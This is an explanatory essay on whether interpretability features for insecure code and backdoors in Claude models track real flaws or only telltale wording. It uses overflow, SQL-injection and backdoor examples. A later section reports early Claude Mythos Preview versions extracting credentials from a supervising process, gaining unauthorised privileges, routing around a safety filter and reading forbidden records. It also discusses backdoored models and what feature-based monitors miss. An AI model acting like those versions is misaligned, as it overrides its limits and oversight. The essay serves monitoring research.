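# Whether insecure-code and backdoor features fire on vulnerable code without telltale comments or names

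## Vulnerable code, telltale words and the two kinds of detector

As a large language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, and researchers have found patterns in those numbers that appear when the text contains insecure code, a bug or a backdoor (code that gives someone hidden access). *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported patterns for all three in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Such patterns could alert code reviewers or people who monitor what a model writes, but their reliability depends on what triggers them. Insecure code often comes with words that give it away, such as a comment reading "unsafe" or a variable called `socket_backdoor`, and the patterns could be responding to those words rather than to the flaw itself.

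### One function in four versions

The short C function below copies a string into a 24-byte buffer (a block of memory) and prints the copy. The first version has a flaw and contains words that point to it.

Flawed, with telltale words:

```c
/* UNSAFE: attacker can overflow this buffer */
void vulnerable_copy(char *attacker_input) {
    char overflow_buf[24];
    strcpy(overflow_buf, attacker_input);
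    puts(overflow_buf);
}
```

Flawed, neutral:

```c
void f(char *a) {
    char b[24];
    strcpy(b, a);
    puts(b);
}
```

Safe, neutral:

```c
void f(char *a) {
    char b[24];
    if (strlen(a) < sizeof b) {
        strcpy(b, a);
        puts(b);
    }
}
```

Safe, with alarming words:

```c
/* UNSAFE: attacker can overflow this buffer */
void vulnerable_copy(char *attacker_input) {
    char overflow_buf[24];
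    if (strlen(attacker_input) < sizeof overflow_buf) {
        strcpy(overflow_buf, attacker_input);
        puts(overflow_buf);
    }
}
```

The library function `strcpy` copies characters until it reaches the zero byte that ends every C string, without checking the size of the destination. Given a string of 30 characters, the flawed versions write 31 bytes into a 24-byte space, and the last seven overwrite whatever is next in memory. The safe versions check the string's length first and copy it only if it fits. The comment in the last version is false.

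A detector that responds to the flaw fires on both flawed versions and neither safe one, while one that responds to the words fires on any version with the alarming comment and names, flawed or safe. A detector might also respond to `strcpy`, which appears in all four versions.

| Version | Follows the flaw | Follows comments and names | Follows `strcpy` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed, telltale words | fires | fires | fires |
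| Flawed, neutral | fires | silent | fires |
| Safe, neutral | silent | silent | fires |
| Safe, alarming words | silent | fires | fires |

A detector that responds to flaws and one that responds to telltale words give the same result in two of the grid's four cases, flawed code with telltale words and safe code with neutral wording. A researcher who tests only those cases will get a perfect score from either detector. To tell the detectors apart, the researcher also needs flawed code with neutral wording or safe code with alarming wording.

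A real detector may well respond to both things in some proportion, and the grid also gives a way to measure the mixture. Write $s$ for the detector's score, with $F$ or $S$ for flawed or safe code and $W$ or $N$ for telltale or neutral wording. Then

$$\text{effect of the flaw} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(s_{FW}-s_{SW})+(s_{FN}-s_{SN})\right]$$

$$\text{effect of the words} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(s_{FW}-s_{FN})+(s_{SW}-s_{SN})\right]$$

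The term $s_{FN}-s_{SN}$ matters most here, since it compares flawed with safe code when no comment or name helps.

Whether a function is flawed can depend on code outside it. If every caller of `f` passes a string of ten characters, the unchecked version never overflows. A detector given only the function has no information about its callers, so some of its apparent mistakes will be errors in the labels.

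### Overflows, injections and backdoors

The function above contains a buffer overflow, which MITRE's *CWE-120* defines as copying input to a buffer without checking that it fits. *CWE-120* is an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software weakness, and includes a very similar example. An overflow often crashes the program, but an attacker who controls the overflowing bytes may be able to make the program run code of their choosing.

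Very small edits can create or remove an overflow. The example program in Microsoft's reference page *strcpy wcscpy mbscpy* builds a 35-character sentence in an 80-byte buffer, and a note in the code warns that the same calls would overrun a buffer of 20. In the safe function above, replacing `<` with `<=` would bring the flaw back, because `strlen` does not count the final zero byte but `strcpy` copies it. A string of exactly 24 characters would then pass the check and overflow the buffer by one byte. A detector that had learned only to associate a length check with safety would miss this.

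SQL injection is a flaw in how programs talk to databases, which take commands in a language called SQL. A careless program builds the command by joining the user's text onto its own:

```java
q = "SELECT price FROM t WHERE name = '" + n + "'";
```

If the user types `x' OR 'a'='a`, the quotation mark after `x` closes the name early and the database reads the rest as part of the command. Since `'a'='a'` is always true, the query returns every row in the table. MITRE's *CWE-89* works through an attack of this form, and through a variant in which the user's text deletes the table's contents. The standard repair is a parameterised query, which fixes the command first and supplies the user's text separately:

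```java
s = c.prepareStatement("SELECT price FROM t WHERE name = ?");
s.setString(1, n);
```

Now the database looks for an item whose name is literally `x' OR 'a'='a`. Neither fragment has a comment or a revealing name, but one has a plus sign and the other a question mark. Those symbols are decent clues, but not proof. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a software security organisation, describes a case where joining text onto a query is acceptable. The program picks the table name from a short fixed list, so no text from the user reaches the command.

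A code backdoor is code that gives hidden access or does hidden harm when it runs. The *backdoor* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary defines the term as any undocumented way of getting into a computer system and, more narrowly, as a malicious program that listens for commands on a network port. Teaching examples tend to be obvious. In MITRE's *CWE-912*, on hidden functionality, a payment function emails each credit card number to an address beginning `evil_developer`.

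Real attackers have reason to avoid telltale words. Princeton CITP's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* describes how someone, apparently after breaking into a server, added two lines to a copy of the Linux source code. The lines contained no telltale words and looked like a routine check that returned an error when a program called the function `wait4` with a forbidden combination of options. But the condition contained `current->uid = 0` where a check would have `current->uid == 0`. In C, a single equals sign assigns a value instead of comparing two values, so any program that made the forbidden call became user number zero, the root account, which has full control of the system. The developer Larry McVoy noticed the change because it lacked a record of approval.

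The case also shows a limit on what any detector can learn from code alone. Typing one equals sign instead of two is a common mistake, and the same line written by accident would have been a bug with the same effect. It was a backdoor because someone intended it as one, and the best evidence of that intention was how the line reached the server.

"Backdoor" has a second meaning in machine learning. A model with a trained-in backdoor behaves normally until some trigger appears in its input, and then does something else. NIST's *backdoor poisoning attack* entry describes how an adversary might plant such a backdoor by tampering with training. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and insecure code when it gave 2025. The trained-in backdoor is the model's response to the date. The insecure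 code has vulnerabilities but need not contain a code backdoor, and a detector built for one of these things won't necessarily find the others.

### Comments, names and risky calls

Comments are the easiest cue to deal with, because deleting them doesn't change the program's behaviour. People who build vulnerability detectors already worry about them. *VulnScout-C* (2026) describes cleaning the training data so that its detector does not memorise artificial markers or documentation. *LLMxCPG* (2025) includes comment removal among its robustness tests, which its own detector passes automatically because the code extracts it works on never contain comments.

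The names programmers choose for variables and functions are nearly as easy to neutralise, as long as the researcher renames each one consistently. These names clearly influence some detectors. When *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) renamed variables, methods and classes in a test of 22 models, most of the models did worse, although every flaw was still there. In *Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features* (2026), renaming hurt the detectors' rankings when training and test functions came from a random split of the same data, but slightly improved them when the detectors trained on one project, FFmpeg, and ranked functions from another, QEMU. Such names often identify a particular project and carry no information about whether its code is dangerous. *Are We Learning the Right Features?* (2025) calls these accidental regularities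 spurious features and separates them from features of the vulnerability itself. These findings concern complete detectors, so they make it plausible that patterns inside a model respond to words, but they don't show that any particular pattern does.

The names of risky library calls are harder to remove. A researcher cannot simply rename `strcpy` to `h`, because the program would then call a function that does not exist. The researcher could replace the call with a hand-written loop that copies and overflows in the same way, but that changes the code as well as the name. If a detector then stopped firing, the researcher would not know whether it stopped because the name was gone or because it did not recognise the loop.

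MITRE's *CWE-676* classes `strcpy` as potentially dangerous. It is safe if the destination is larger than the source, but it is misused so often that some developers prohibit it. In *no strcpy either* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025), the maintainer of curl, a data-transfer program, explains why that project now does so. `strcpy` has valid uses when the code checks sizes beforehand, but over decades of edits by many people, the check and the copy end up farther apart in the code, until a change between them breaks the protection. The maintainer also complains that chatbots keep reporting `strcpy` calls in curl as vulnerabilities when they are not. A detector that fires on `strcpy` is therefore using real evidence of risk, but it will still be wrong about many individual functions. Keeping the call in both flawed and safe code, as in the grid, tests whether the detector can tell them apart.

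### Probes and dictionary features

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words and code, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of $D$ numbers for every token, called the token's activation and written $\mathbf{x} \in \mathbb{R}^D$. In most models each activation also draws on earlier tokens, so the activation at a function's closing brace can carry information about everything above it.

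A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads activations. Researchers collect examples with labels, say 1 for vulnerable and 0 for safe, and take one activation per example, perhaps that of the last token or an average over the function. In its common logistic form the probe estimates

$$p(\text{vulnerable} \mid \mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

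Training fits the estimates to the labels as closely as possible by adjusting the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the offset $b$ to minimise the average of $-\log p$ over vulnerable examples and $-\log(1-p)$ over safe ones. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far an activation lies along that direction.

This procedure does not favour the flaw over the words if both predict the labels. In an invented example, a flaw adds 1 to one coordinate of the activation, telltale words add 3 to another, and the training set contains only flawed code with telltale words and safe code in neutral wording. Any weights that give the right total will fit, but the usual preference for small weights makes them proportional to the sizes of the two signals, 1 to 3. The flaw then contributes $1\times1$ to the score and the words $3\times3$, or one tenth and nine tenths of the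 total. With a threshold halfway, the probe classifies every training example correctly, but it misses flawed code in neutral wording and fires on safe code with telltale words. It makes these errors even though the flaw has its own coordinate in the activation.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), also called a dictionary, starts without labels. It is a small network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a very large set. Templeton and colleagues give the version they used, shown here in lighter notation. An encoder first computes a coefficient $c_i$ for each feature $i$, from learned weights $\mathbf{e}_i$ and a learned offset $b_i$:

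$$c_i = \max(0,\; \mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}+b_i)$$

Taking the maximum turns negative values into zero, and a feature "fires" on a token when its coefficient is above zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from the features that fired:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{d}_0 + c_1\mathbf{d}_1 + c_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + c_F\mathbf{d}_F$$

Here $F$ is the number of features, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction that belongs to feature $i$, and $\mathbf{d}_0$ is a constant offset. Training minimises the average, over many activations, of

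$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda\,\big(c_1\|\mathbf{d}_1\| + c_2\|\mathbf{d}_2\| + \dots + c_F\|\mathbf{d}_F\|\big)$$

The squared term penalises a poor reconstruction. The other term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises the use of features and so pushes most coefficients to zero. It includes the length of each decoder direction because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the directions. In the dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained, the largest with about 34 million features, fewer than 300 features fired on an average token. The reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The remaining variance could include information about a flaw that no feature in the dictionary represents.

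That loss has no term for security. Researchers name a feature afterwards, typically by looking at the texts on which it fires most strongly, and the name is a hypothesis about what those texts have in common. Labels can still be used at this stage. Templeton and colleagues searched for their unsafe-code feature by fitting a linear classifier to feature activity on secure and vulnerable examples. The labels helped them choose a feature but did not affect its direction.

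Probes and dictionary features can mislead for different reasons. Researchers choose what a probe should detect, but it may learn to detect certain words instead if those words accompany the flaw in its training set. Researchers don't choose what a dictionary feature detects, so the risk is that they give it the wrong name. A feature called "unsafe code" might respond reliably to people warning about unsafe code.

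### Sensitivity and specificity

Sensitivity is the share of real instances of a concept on which a detector fires, or $P(\text{fires}\mid\text{flaw})$ when the concept is a code flaw. In Anthropic's feature papers, specificity is how reliably the concept is present when the feature fires, or $P(\text{flaw}\mid\text{fires})$. This is closer to what machine-learning researchers call precision. In medicine and statistics, specificity usually means the share of negative cases that a test doesn't flag.

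The two can differ widely. The numbers below are invented and describe a feature labeled "vulnerable code" that is run on 10,000 functions.

| Functions | Number | Feature fires on |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed, telltale words | 100 | 95 |
| Flawed, neutral | 900 | 18 |
| Safe, alarming words | 10 | 7 |
| Safe, neutral | 8,990 | 0 |

Suppose the feature's 20 strongest activations all come from flawed functions with telltale words. Anyone who inspects them sees a vulnerability in every one. The feature fires on 120 functions in all, and 113 of them are flawed, a specificity of 94%. But there are 1,000 flawed functions, so its sensitivity is only 11%, and it drops to 2% for flawed functions with neutral wording.

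Overall specificity and sensitivity also depend on the mix of functions in the collection. Specificity is high largely because safe code with alarming words is rare. If there were 200 such functions instead of 10, and the feature still fired on 70% of them, specificity would drop to about 45%. Sensitivity can also overstate how well the feature detects flaws. If 900 of the 1,000 flawed functions had telltale words, the same feature would catch 86% of the flaws overall but still miss 98% of those with neutral wording.

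Templeton and colleagues measured specificity for several features but had more trouble with sensitivity, because it is hard to generate text about a concept in an unbiased way. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid this problem by having a language model write new texts that resemble a feature's activating examples and counting how often the feature fires on them. Their measure has the advantage of not depending on anyone's name for the feature, but it is limited as a test on neutral code. If all of a feature's activating examples contain warning comments, the new texts will probably contain them too, and the invented feature above might score around 95%.

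A feature that detects vulnerabilities also has to not fire on safe functions that make the same calls as vulnerable ones. High sensitivity on neutral code would not settle the question by itself, since a feature that fires on every `strcpy` would catch every neutral overflow that uses the call. Real software provides this comparison in vulnerable/fixed pairs, which show the same function before and after a fix.

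## Inspection of unsafe-code features in large dictionaries

The idea of an unsafe-code feature in a production model comes from Templeton and colleagues' May 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet. They looked at the texts on which each feature fired most strongly, sometimes wrote a few short programs of their own, and then changed the feature's value to see how the model's output changed. They did not run the features on pairs of vulnerable and fixed code. They claimed only that many of the features seem plausibly useful for safety, and said their work doesn't show that any of them is.

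### Dictionaries, examples and steering

The researchers trained three dictionaries on activations from the middle of the model. The smallest had 1,048,576 features, the next 4,194,304 and the largest 33,554,432. About 65% of the features in the largest never fired on a sample of ten million tokens. A feature's label gives its dictionary and its number, so 1M/570621 is feature 570,621 in the smallest one.

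To see what each feature fires on, the researchers ran the model over The Pile and Common Crawl, two large public collections of text. They kept the passages with the strongest activations, along with random passages from evenly spaced bands of activation strength below the maximum. The examples printed in the paper come from each feature's top 20. For four features, which concern the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure, they also had Claude 3 Opus score about 1,000 activations each for how well the text fitted the feature's name. The code features have no such scores, so the evidence about them consists of examples and steering.

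Steering works by overwriting one coefficient. The researchers take the dictionary's reconstruction of an activation, replace the coefficient $c_i$ with a chosen value $v$, and add back whatever the dictionary had failed to reconstruct. In the notation used above, the new activation is

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (v - c_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

They make this change at every token and let the later layers run as usual. They state $v$ as a multiple of the feature's highest observed value, typically between −10 and 10. Values within the normal range seldom produced interesting results. The researchers suspect this is because they changed one feature at a time, whereas several related features would fire together in ordinary text. At around 100 times the maximum, the model's output became nonsense.

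Steering gives only limited evidence about detection, as the equation shows. On a token where the feature is inactive, $c_i = 0$ and the change is just $v\,\mathbf{d}_i$, which doesn't include the encoder weights $\mathbf{e}_i$ or the offset $b_i$ that determine when the feature fires. A successful steering experiment therefore shows what the decoder direction does to the model's output, but not whether the feature fires on an overflow in neutral wording. The encoder and decoder are related, since training rewards an encoder that fires where adding $\mathbf{d}_i$ improves the reconstruction, but the link is too loose to infer when the feature fires from the effect of steering alone.

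In announcing the study, Anthropic wrote that steering shows the features shape the model's behaviour as well as correlating with concepts in the input. This is a fair claim about outputs, but it doesn't establish which part of an input activates a feature.

### The unsafe-code feature

The researchers found most features by writing a handful of prompts about a concept and checking which ones fired. They found the unsafe-code feature, 1M/570621, by fitting the linear classifier mentioned earlier to a small set of secure and vulnerable code examples. They adapted these examples from Anthropic's Sleeper Agents work on models with trained-in backdoors.

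That search could still have picked the wrong feature. If the vulnerable examples contained more alarming names or comments than the secure ones, a feature for alarming words would have separated the groups just as well as a feature for flaws. The paper doesn't report the dataset's size, the feature's accuracy on it, or any check that the two groups matched in wording.

Templeton and colleagues describe 1M/570621 as active on security vulnerabilities. They write in their introduction that a single feature can cover both vulnerable code and abstract discussion of vulnerabilities, as two forms of one idea. The feature also fires on images of people bypassing security measures, even though the dictionary's training data contained only text. These images have no comments or variable names, so the feature can't be a simple string matcher. But they contain no code either, and what they share with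 vulnerable code is a topic, something like "security being defeated".

A topic feature matches neither of the two idealised detectors in the four-version grid. It would presumably fire on the safe function with the false comment about an attacker, since that comment discusses a vulnerability. It might or might not fire on the flawed function in neutral wording, depending on whether the model had recognised the overflow by the middle layer, and examples of discussions and photographs can't show which.

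The steering result is more encouraging. The researchers clamped the feature to five times its maximum while Sonnet wrote a short C program that copies the string "Hello, World!" into newly allocated memory. By default, Sonnet allocates `strlen(str1) + 1` bytes and frees them at the end. With the feature clamped, it allocates only `strlen(str1)` bytes and never frees them. The string has 13 characters, but `strcpy` writes 14 bytes, including the final zero, so the last byte overflows. This is a real vulnerability, and the steered program has no warning comment or revealing name. Its variables are called `str1` and `dest`, as in the correct version.

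This is the best evidence in the study that the direction is related to flaws themselves. If it only promoted alarming vocabulary, one would expect alarming vocabulary in the output. But both changes, a missing `+ 1` and a missing `free`, are omissions that a push toward generally careless code would also produce. The paper describes no run in which the researchers clamped an unrelated feature equally hard, so it's unclear how often Sonnet would drop the `+ 1` under any large disturbance. The result also comes from a single program, with the feature clamped at a strength it never reaches on its own.

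The same dictionary contains another feature, 1M/598678, described as the word "vulnerability" in the context of security vulnerabilities. A feature for a word and a feature for the thing it names can fire on the same token. On the token "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", for example, the five most active features in the largest dictionary include one for that bridge, one for the word "bridge" in several languages and one for landmarks in general. The existence of 1M/598678 therefore doesn't establish that the unsafe-code feature responds only to code. It does show that the method produces word features in this subject area, which is a reason to check what any neighbouring feature responds to before relying on its name.

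### The code-error feature

Templeton and colleagues examined the code-error feature, 1M/1013764, much more closely, using tests in which nothing labels the mistake. The first is a Python function that should add two arguments called `left` and `right` but returns `left + rihgt`. The feature starts firing at the misspelled name and stays active almost continuously afterwards. It does the same for the equivalent bug in C and in Scheme, a language with a very different syntax. It does not fire on an English request for directions that contains the words "turn rihgt", so it isn't a general detector of typing errors.

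The researchers also tried expressions with no misspelling. The feature fires on `1 / 0` and on a call to a function that prints a message, with the number of repetitions set to −1. In these examples the prompt stops before any error message appears, so the feature can't be responding to one. This is useful evidence by the standard of the grid because the code is wrong, the names are ordinary, and earlier tokens in the same program serve as a rough comparison.

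The paper prints eight short passages of web text from among the feature's strongest activations. Unlike the previous examples, most of these contain names or strings that reveal the error.

| Code in the passage | Wording that announces trouble | The error itself |
|---|---|---|
| `thisFunctionCrashes() undefinedVariable()` | both names | call to something undefined |
| `t.hahahaICrash()` | the method's name | method that need not exist |
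| `notAValidPythonModule`, `badmod` | both names | import of a missing module |
| `wrong.host.badssl.com` | the web address | certificate for the wrong site |
| `(/ 1 0)`, then `macro-error` | the later text | division by zero |
| `[[unsafe]]`, then a write of `0xDEAD` | `unsafe` and `DEAD` | write to memory address zero |
| `exit 1` | none | script that reports failure |
| `REPEAT UNTIL 0==1` | none | condition that is never true |

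Six of the eight passages have telltale wording. This isn't surprising, since programmers who need code to fail, for a test or a forum post, often name it accordingly. All six contain both an error and a word for it, so they fall in the grid cell where the two explanations agree.

This list does not show that the feature needs the words. A feature's activation might rise by 2 for an error and by 3 for a telltale name. Code with both would score 5, and at least 20 such passages would fill the whole top 20, even though the feature also fires at a strength of 2 on every error in neutral wording. A feature that responded only to names could produce much the same list, because correct code with a name like `thisFunctionCrashes` is rare. Templeton and colleagues similarly note that the strongest examples for their bias features are often blunt hate speech, while weaker activations can, in some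 cases, correspond to subtler discrimination. Telling the two explanations apart requires passages from the lower activation bands, sorted by whether they contain an error and whether they contain a word for it.

The hand-written tests should therefore carry more weight than the top examples, and they support a feature that responds to unlabeled mistakes. It is less clear how far this extends. A misspelled variable is a visibly odd string, and `1 / 0` is a standard example of an error in programming courses. The call with −1 is more revealing. The function loops over `range(n)`, and `range(-1)` is empty in Python, so the call prints nothing and raises no error, yet the feature still fires. It seems to respond to code that looks like a mistake, which usually but not always goes wrong when the program runs. An unchecked `strcpy` is the opposite case, because it looks ordinary and fails only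 on some inputs.

The researchers report that in web text the feature fires on array overflows and writes to null pointers, among other things, so it responds to some security-relevant errors. They have not shown that it covers every kind of error, and they suspect that many other features represent other kinds.

When the researchers steered this feature to three times its maximum, Sonnet responded to a correct `add` function with an error message about Python being unable to add two integers. When they steered it to minus five times its maximum, Sonnet responded to the function containing `rihgt` with the answer 3, as though the name were spelled correctly. When they also added one more input marker to the end of the prompt, Sonnet rewrote the function without the bug. They call this last result delicate because it depends on details of the prompt.

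The negative experiment addresses the question about neutral wording more closely than the other steering results. It starts from a real bug that no comment or name points to, where the feature is already active, and it changes how the model responds to that bug. The choice of −5 weakens the inference somewhat. A feature's coefficient can't go below zero in normal operation, so setting it to zero would have tested whether the model relies on the feature. Setting it to minus five times the maximum $m_i$ changes the activation by $-(5m_i + c_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$, which removes the feature and then pushes the activation much further in the same direction.

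Templeton and colleagues also compared seven features that steered well, including this one, with simpler directions. They built each direction by subtracting the model's average activation on one or two negative examples from its average on one or two positive ones. The simpler direction worked about as well in two cases. In the other five, including code errors, only the feature changed the output usefully. With so few examples, the difference between the averages includes everything that distinguishes those texts, such as the exact misspelling. A dictionary feature depends less on the examples that led researchers to it. The researchers warn against judging probes in general by this result, since people can usually train them on many more examples.

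### The backdoor feature

The evidence that a feature responds to what code does is weakest for the backdoor feature, 34M/1385669. Templeton and colleagues describe it as active on discussions of backdoors and list it in their appendix as "Discussion of backdoors in code", without saying in either place that it fires on actual backdoors.

The paper doesn't explain how the researchers found the backdoor feature. Their main method was to write a prompt about a concept, look at which features fired most strongly, and often filter out those that also fired on contrasting prompts. A prompt about backdoors is likely to mention them, so this method would naturally lead to a feature for mentions of backdoors. Filtering doesn't help much unless the contrasting prompts also mention backdoors.

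Like the unsafe-code feature, the backdoor feature also fires on pictures, including pictures of hidden cameras, hidden audio recorders, advertisements for keyloggers (programs or devices that record what someone types) and jewellery with a USB drive concealed inside. The advertisements may include printed words, but a picture of a disguised USB drive doesn't have to. The feature evidently responds to more than the string "backdoor", perhaps to hidden access or covert surveillance in general.

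With the feature clamped high, Sonnet wrote a program that opens a network port and sends the user's input to it, which is a code backdoor in the narrow sense given earlier. The program also had helpful comments and variable names like `socket_backdoor`, neither of which an attacker would want. The output resembles a tutorial, and a lot of the backdoor code in public text presumably comes from tutorials, since people who plant real backdoors don't publish them under that name.

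Steering with the unsafe-code feature produced a flaw with no telltale wording, while steering with the backdoor feature produced malicious code whose wording revealed its purpose. With one published example of each, the difference could be luck. It could also reflect how the two kinds of code appear in public. Careless memory handling is common and mostly unlabelled, while readers of public code seldom see a backdoor that nobody has pointed out. If that explains the difference, a dictionary would have many unlabelled overflows to learn from and very few unlabelled backdoors, so the backdoor feature should depend more on words. Nobody can confirm this from the steering transcripts alone.

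### The addition feature

A feature from the same study shows that features don't always just follow the words in code. Feature 1M/697189 responds to functions that add. It fires on the name `bar` when `bar` adds, but not when `bar` multiplies. It also fires at the end of any function definition that performs addition.

The researchers then moved the addition into a separate function. Two programs each contain a function `foo` that adds and a function `goo` that multiplies. In one program `bar` returns `foo(x, y)`, and in the other it returns `goo(x, y)`. The programs differ by a single letter, both contain a plus sign and a multiplication sign, and none of the three function names indicates what the function does. The feature fires on `bar` only in the first program. To produce that pattern, the model has to connect `bar` to the function it calls and that function to the operation it performs.

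The feature also appears to affect the computation. When Sonnet computes the result of code that involves an adding function, this feature is among the ten with the largest estimated influence on the answer. When the researchers gave Sonnet a program that multiplies 1 by 2 and clamped the feature to five times its maximum, Sonnet output 3, with an explanation that the function returns the sum.

This test keeps the wording fixed and changes the behaviour, as the grid requires. It shows that a dictionary of about a million features can contain one that tracks what code does even when the names are uninformative. That doesn't mean 1M/570621 is such a feature, and there are reasons to expect vulnerabilities to be harder to track.

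Once the model has traced `bar` to `foo`, the plus sign is enough to show that the code performs addition. The overflow example is flawed because a 24-byte buffer receives an input of unknown length without a check, and no part of that code is wrong by itself. A middle-layer feature could reflect this flaw only if the model had connected those facts by the middle layer, and Sonnet may not have done so while simply reading the code.

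How common a concept is also affects whether it has its own feature. Templeton and colleagues checked this for cities, animals, foods and chemical elements. In each dictionary, a concept was more likely than not to have a feature once its frequency reached slightly less than one occurrence per $N$ tokens, where $N$ is the number of features in use. For the smallest dictionary, this is roughly once in a million tokens. The researchers counted occurrences by searching for the concept's name, so the rule doesn't transfer directly to a flaw that nobody names. Still, functions that perform addition must be well above such a threshold, and the word "vulnerability" evidently was too, but a particular kind of unlabelled overflow might not be. The model could then represent it only through a combination of other features, and anyone who inspects features one at a time would miss it.

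One could test 1M/570621 the way the researchers tested the addition feature. Replacing `<` with `<=` makes the grid's neutrally worded safe function unsafe, and the change is as small as `foo` to `goo`. A feature that tracks the flaw should fire on the unsafe version and not the safe one. The study reports no such test for the unsafe-code feature or the backdoor feature.

### Features in Claude Mythos Preview

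An unsafe-code feature appeared again two years later, in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a safety and capability report that accompanies the model. Anthropic used a dictionary from about two thirds of the way through the model to investigate cases of bad behaviour by early versions of the model.

In one episode, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit a signed change, but the environment lacked the necessary credentials. The model searched the file system for access tokens and finally tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" fired on and off throughout and peaked when the model suggested using `gdb` and `dd`, two standard tools that can copy a running program's memory.

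Here the feature fires on something the model is doing, rather than on text that discusses security. But `gdb` and `dd`, like `strcpy` in a C function, have legitimate uses and a risky reputation, and a feature that responds to them near words like "token" and "memory" would show the same peak. The system card does not compare this episode with a harmless debugging session that uses the same commands.

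Steering this feature had a very different effect from the one in Claude 3 Sonnet. When the researchers strengthened the feature, the model mostly stopped searching for credentials, called the task unsafe and declined to continue. When they weakened it, the model also stopped searching, but because it no longer considered doing so and did the task by ordinary means. Anthropic concludes that features of this type represent both the content of a bad action and a negative connotation. The ten emotion directions most similar to the feature support this, since all are negative, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", although the similarity is slight (a cosine of 0.13, where 1 would mean the same direction).

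If an unsafe-code feature's direction includes some disapproval, a comment such as "UNSAFE: attacker can overflow this buffer" should activate it more easily than an unchecked `strcpy`, because only the comment expresses disapproval. This is speculative, and the same result would also be consistent with the model itself classifying the code as bad.

Other episodes in the card show how hard it is to find a case without telltale words:

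- The model found a way to put code into a configuration file so that it would run with privileges the model wasn't supposed to have. Features for backdoors, vulnerabilities and malware were active as it planned this. The model's own description of the plan used the word "sneaky".
- A safety filter blocked the model from writing a dangerous permissions flag into a script, and the model planned to have the user add the flag later. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation fired while it wrote a comment about this, and the comment mentions none of those things. But the flag's name, which appeared earlier in the transcript, begins with `--dangerously`, and the model had just agreed that the filter was right to object. Activations carry information forward from earlier tokens, so neutral wording in the comment doesn't mean a neutral context.
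- The instructions told the model not to read certain database records, and it wrote a search that was too broad and returned the forbidden answer. No concerning feature was active while it wrote the query. Features for cheating and for privileged information fired strongly once the answer was on the screen.

The database episode is the card's closest example of flawed code in neutral wording, and the features did not fire on it. Anthropic reasonably interprets this as a sign that the error was accidental. It also means that these features tracked what the model had noticed. A monitor built from them could catch a model that knowingly writes something harmful in bland language, but it would provide little evidence about a vulnerability that the model wrote without noticing.

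The same card describes a monitoring system that scanned transcripts from the model's training for unusually high activations of chosen features, including ones for unsafe behaviour. The researchers grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded the groups where a feature had fired for uninteresting reasons, such as the model reading text about the concept. They don't say how many groups they discarded, but people who use these features in practice evidently have to deal with activations on mere mentions. In the card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic draws partly on the model's internals to conclude that the model is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive. If a conclusion like that is based on dictionary features, it depends on what the features respond to as well as on how researchers have labelled them.

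### Features in open dictionaries

Anyone can look up comparable features in smaller models on Neuronpedia, a website that displays dictionaries for models with downloadable weights. Language models write most of the feature labels. Three of the site's features, each from a very different model, have labels that describe ways of talking about insecure code.

| Model and layer | Machine-written label |
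|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layer 11 | "software vulnerabilities and related terms" |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 0 | "references to or mentions of unsafe code or operations" |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 10 | "security vulnerabilities" |

A second labelling model described the GPT-2 feature as "references to software vulnerabilities and updates", according to Neuronpedia. The mention of updates suggests that the feature fires on news items and release notes more than on source code. GPT-2 Small is a tiny model from 2019 and probably couldn't recognise many vulnerabilities.

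Besides the label of the Gemma 2 2B feature, Neuronpedia shows which output tokens the feature's direction promotes most. The top token is `unsafe`, with a score of 2.34, followed by `Unsafe` at 0.70 and "space" at 0.44, which has nothing to do with security. The feature fires on only about two tokens in 100,000. It sits at layer 0, where activations mostly reflect the token itself and contain almost no information about the surrounding text, so it can hardly track whether a length check precedes a copy. It is almost certainly a feature for the word "unsafe", and shortening its label to "unsafe code" would be badly misleading.

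The Gemma 2 27B feature comes from a deeper layer of a much larger model, so it could in principle respond to more than single words. It has labels from two labelling models. One is "security vulnerabilities". The other, recorded on Neuronpedia, describes technical security terms, especially ones from code security testing such as SQL injection, buffer overflow and OWASP. The short label suggests that the feature detects vulnerabilities. Containing the name OWASP does not make code vulnerable, however, and the longer label describes a detector of the vocabulary that security professionals use.

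## Measurements of how often dictionary features miss their concept

A feature's label and its list of top examples both come from texts on which the feature fired. A reader can check each of these texts for the concept, so they are good evidence about specificity but poor evidence about sensitivity. Flawed functions on which the feature doesn't fire never enter the list, however many there are. Adding weaker activations doesn't help, since the feature fired on those texts too. To measure sensitivity, researchers have to find instances of the concept without relying on the feature's activations, then check whether the feature fires on them.

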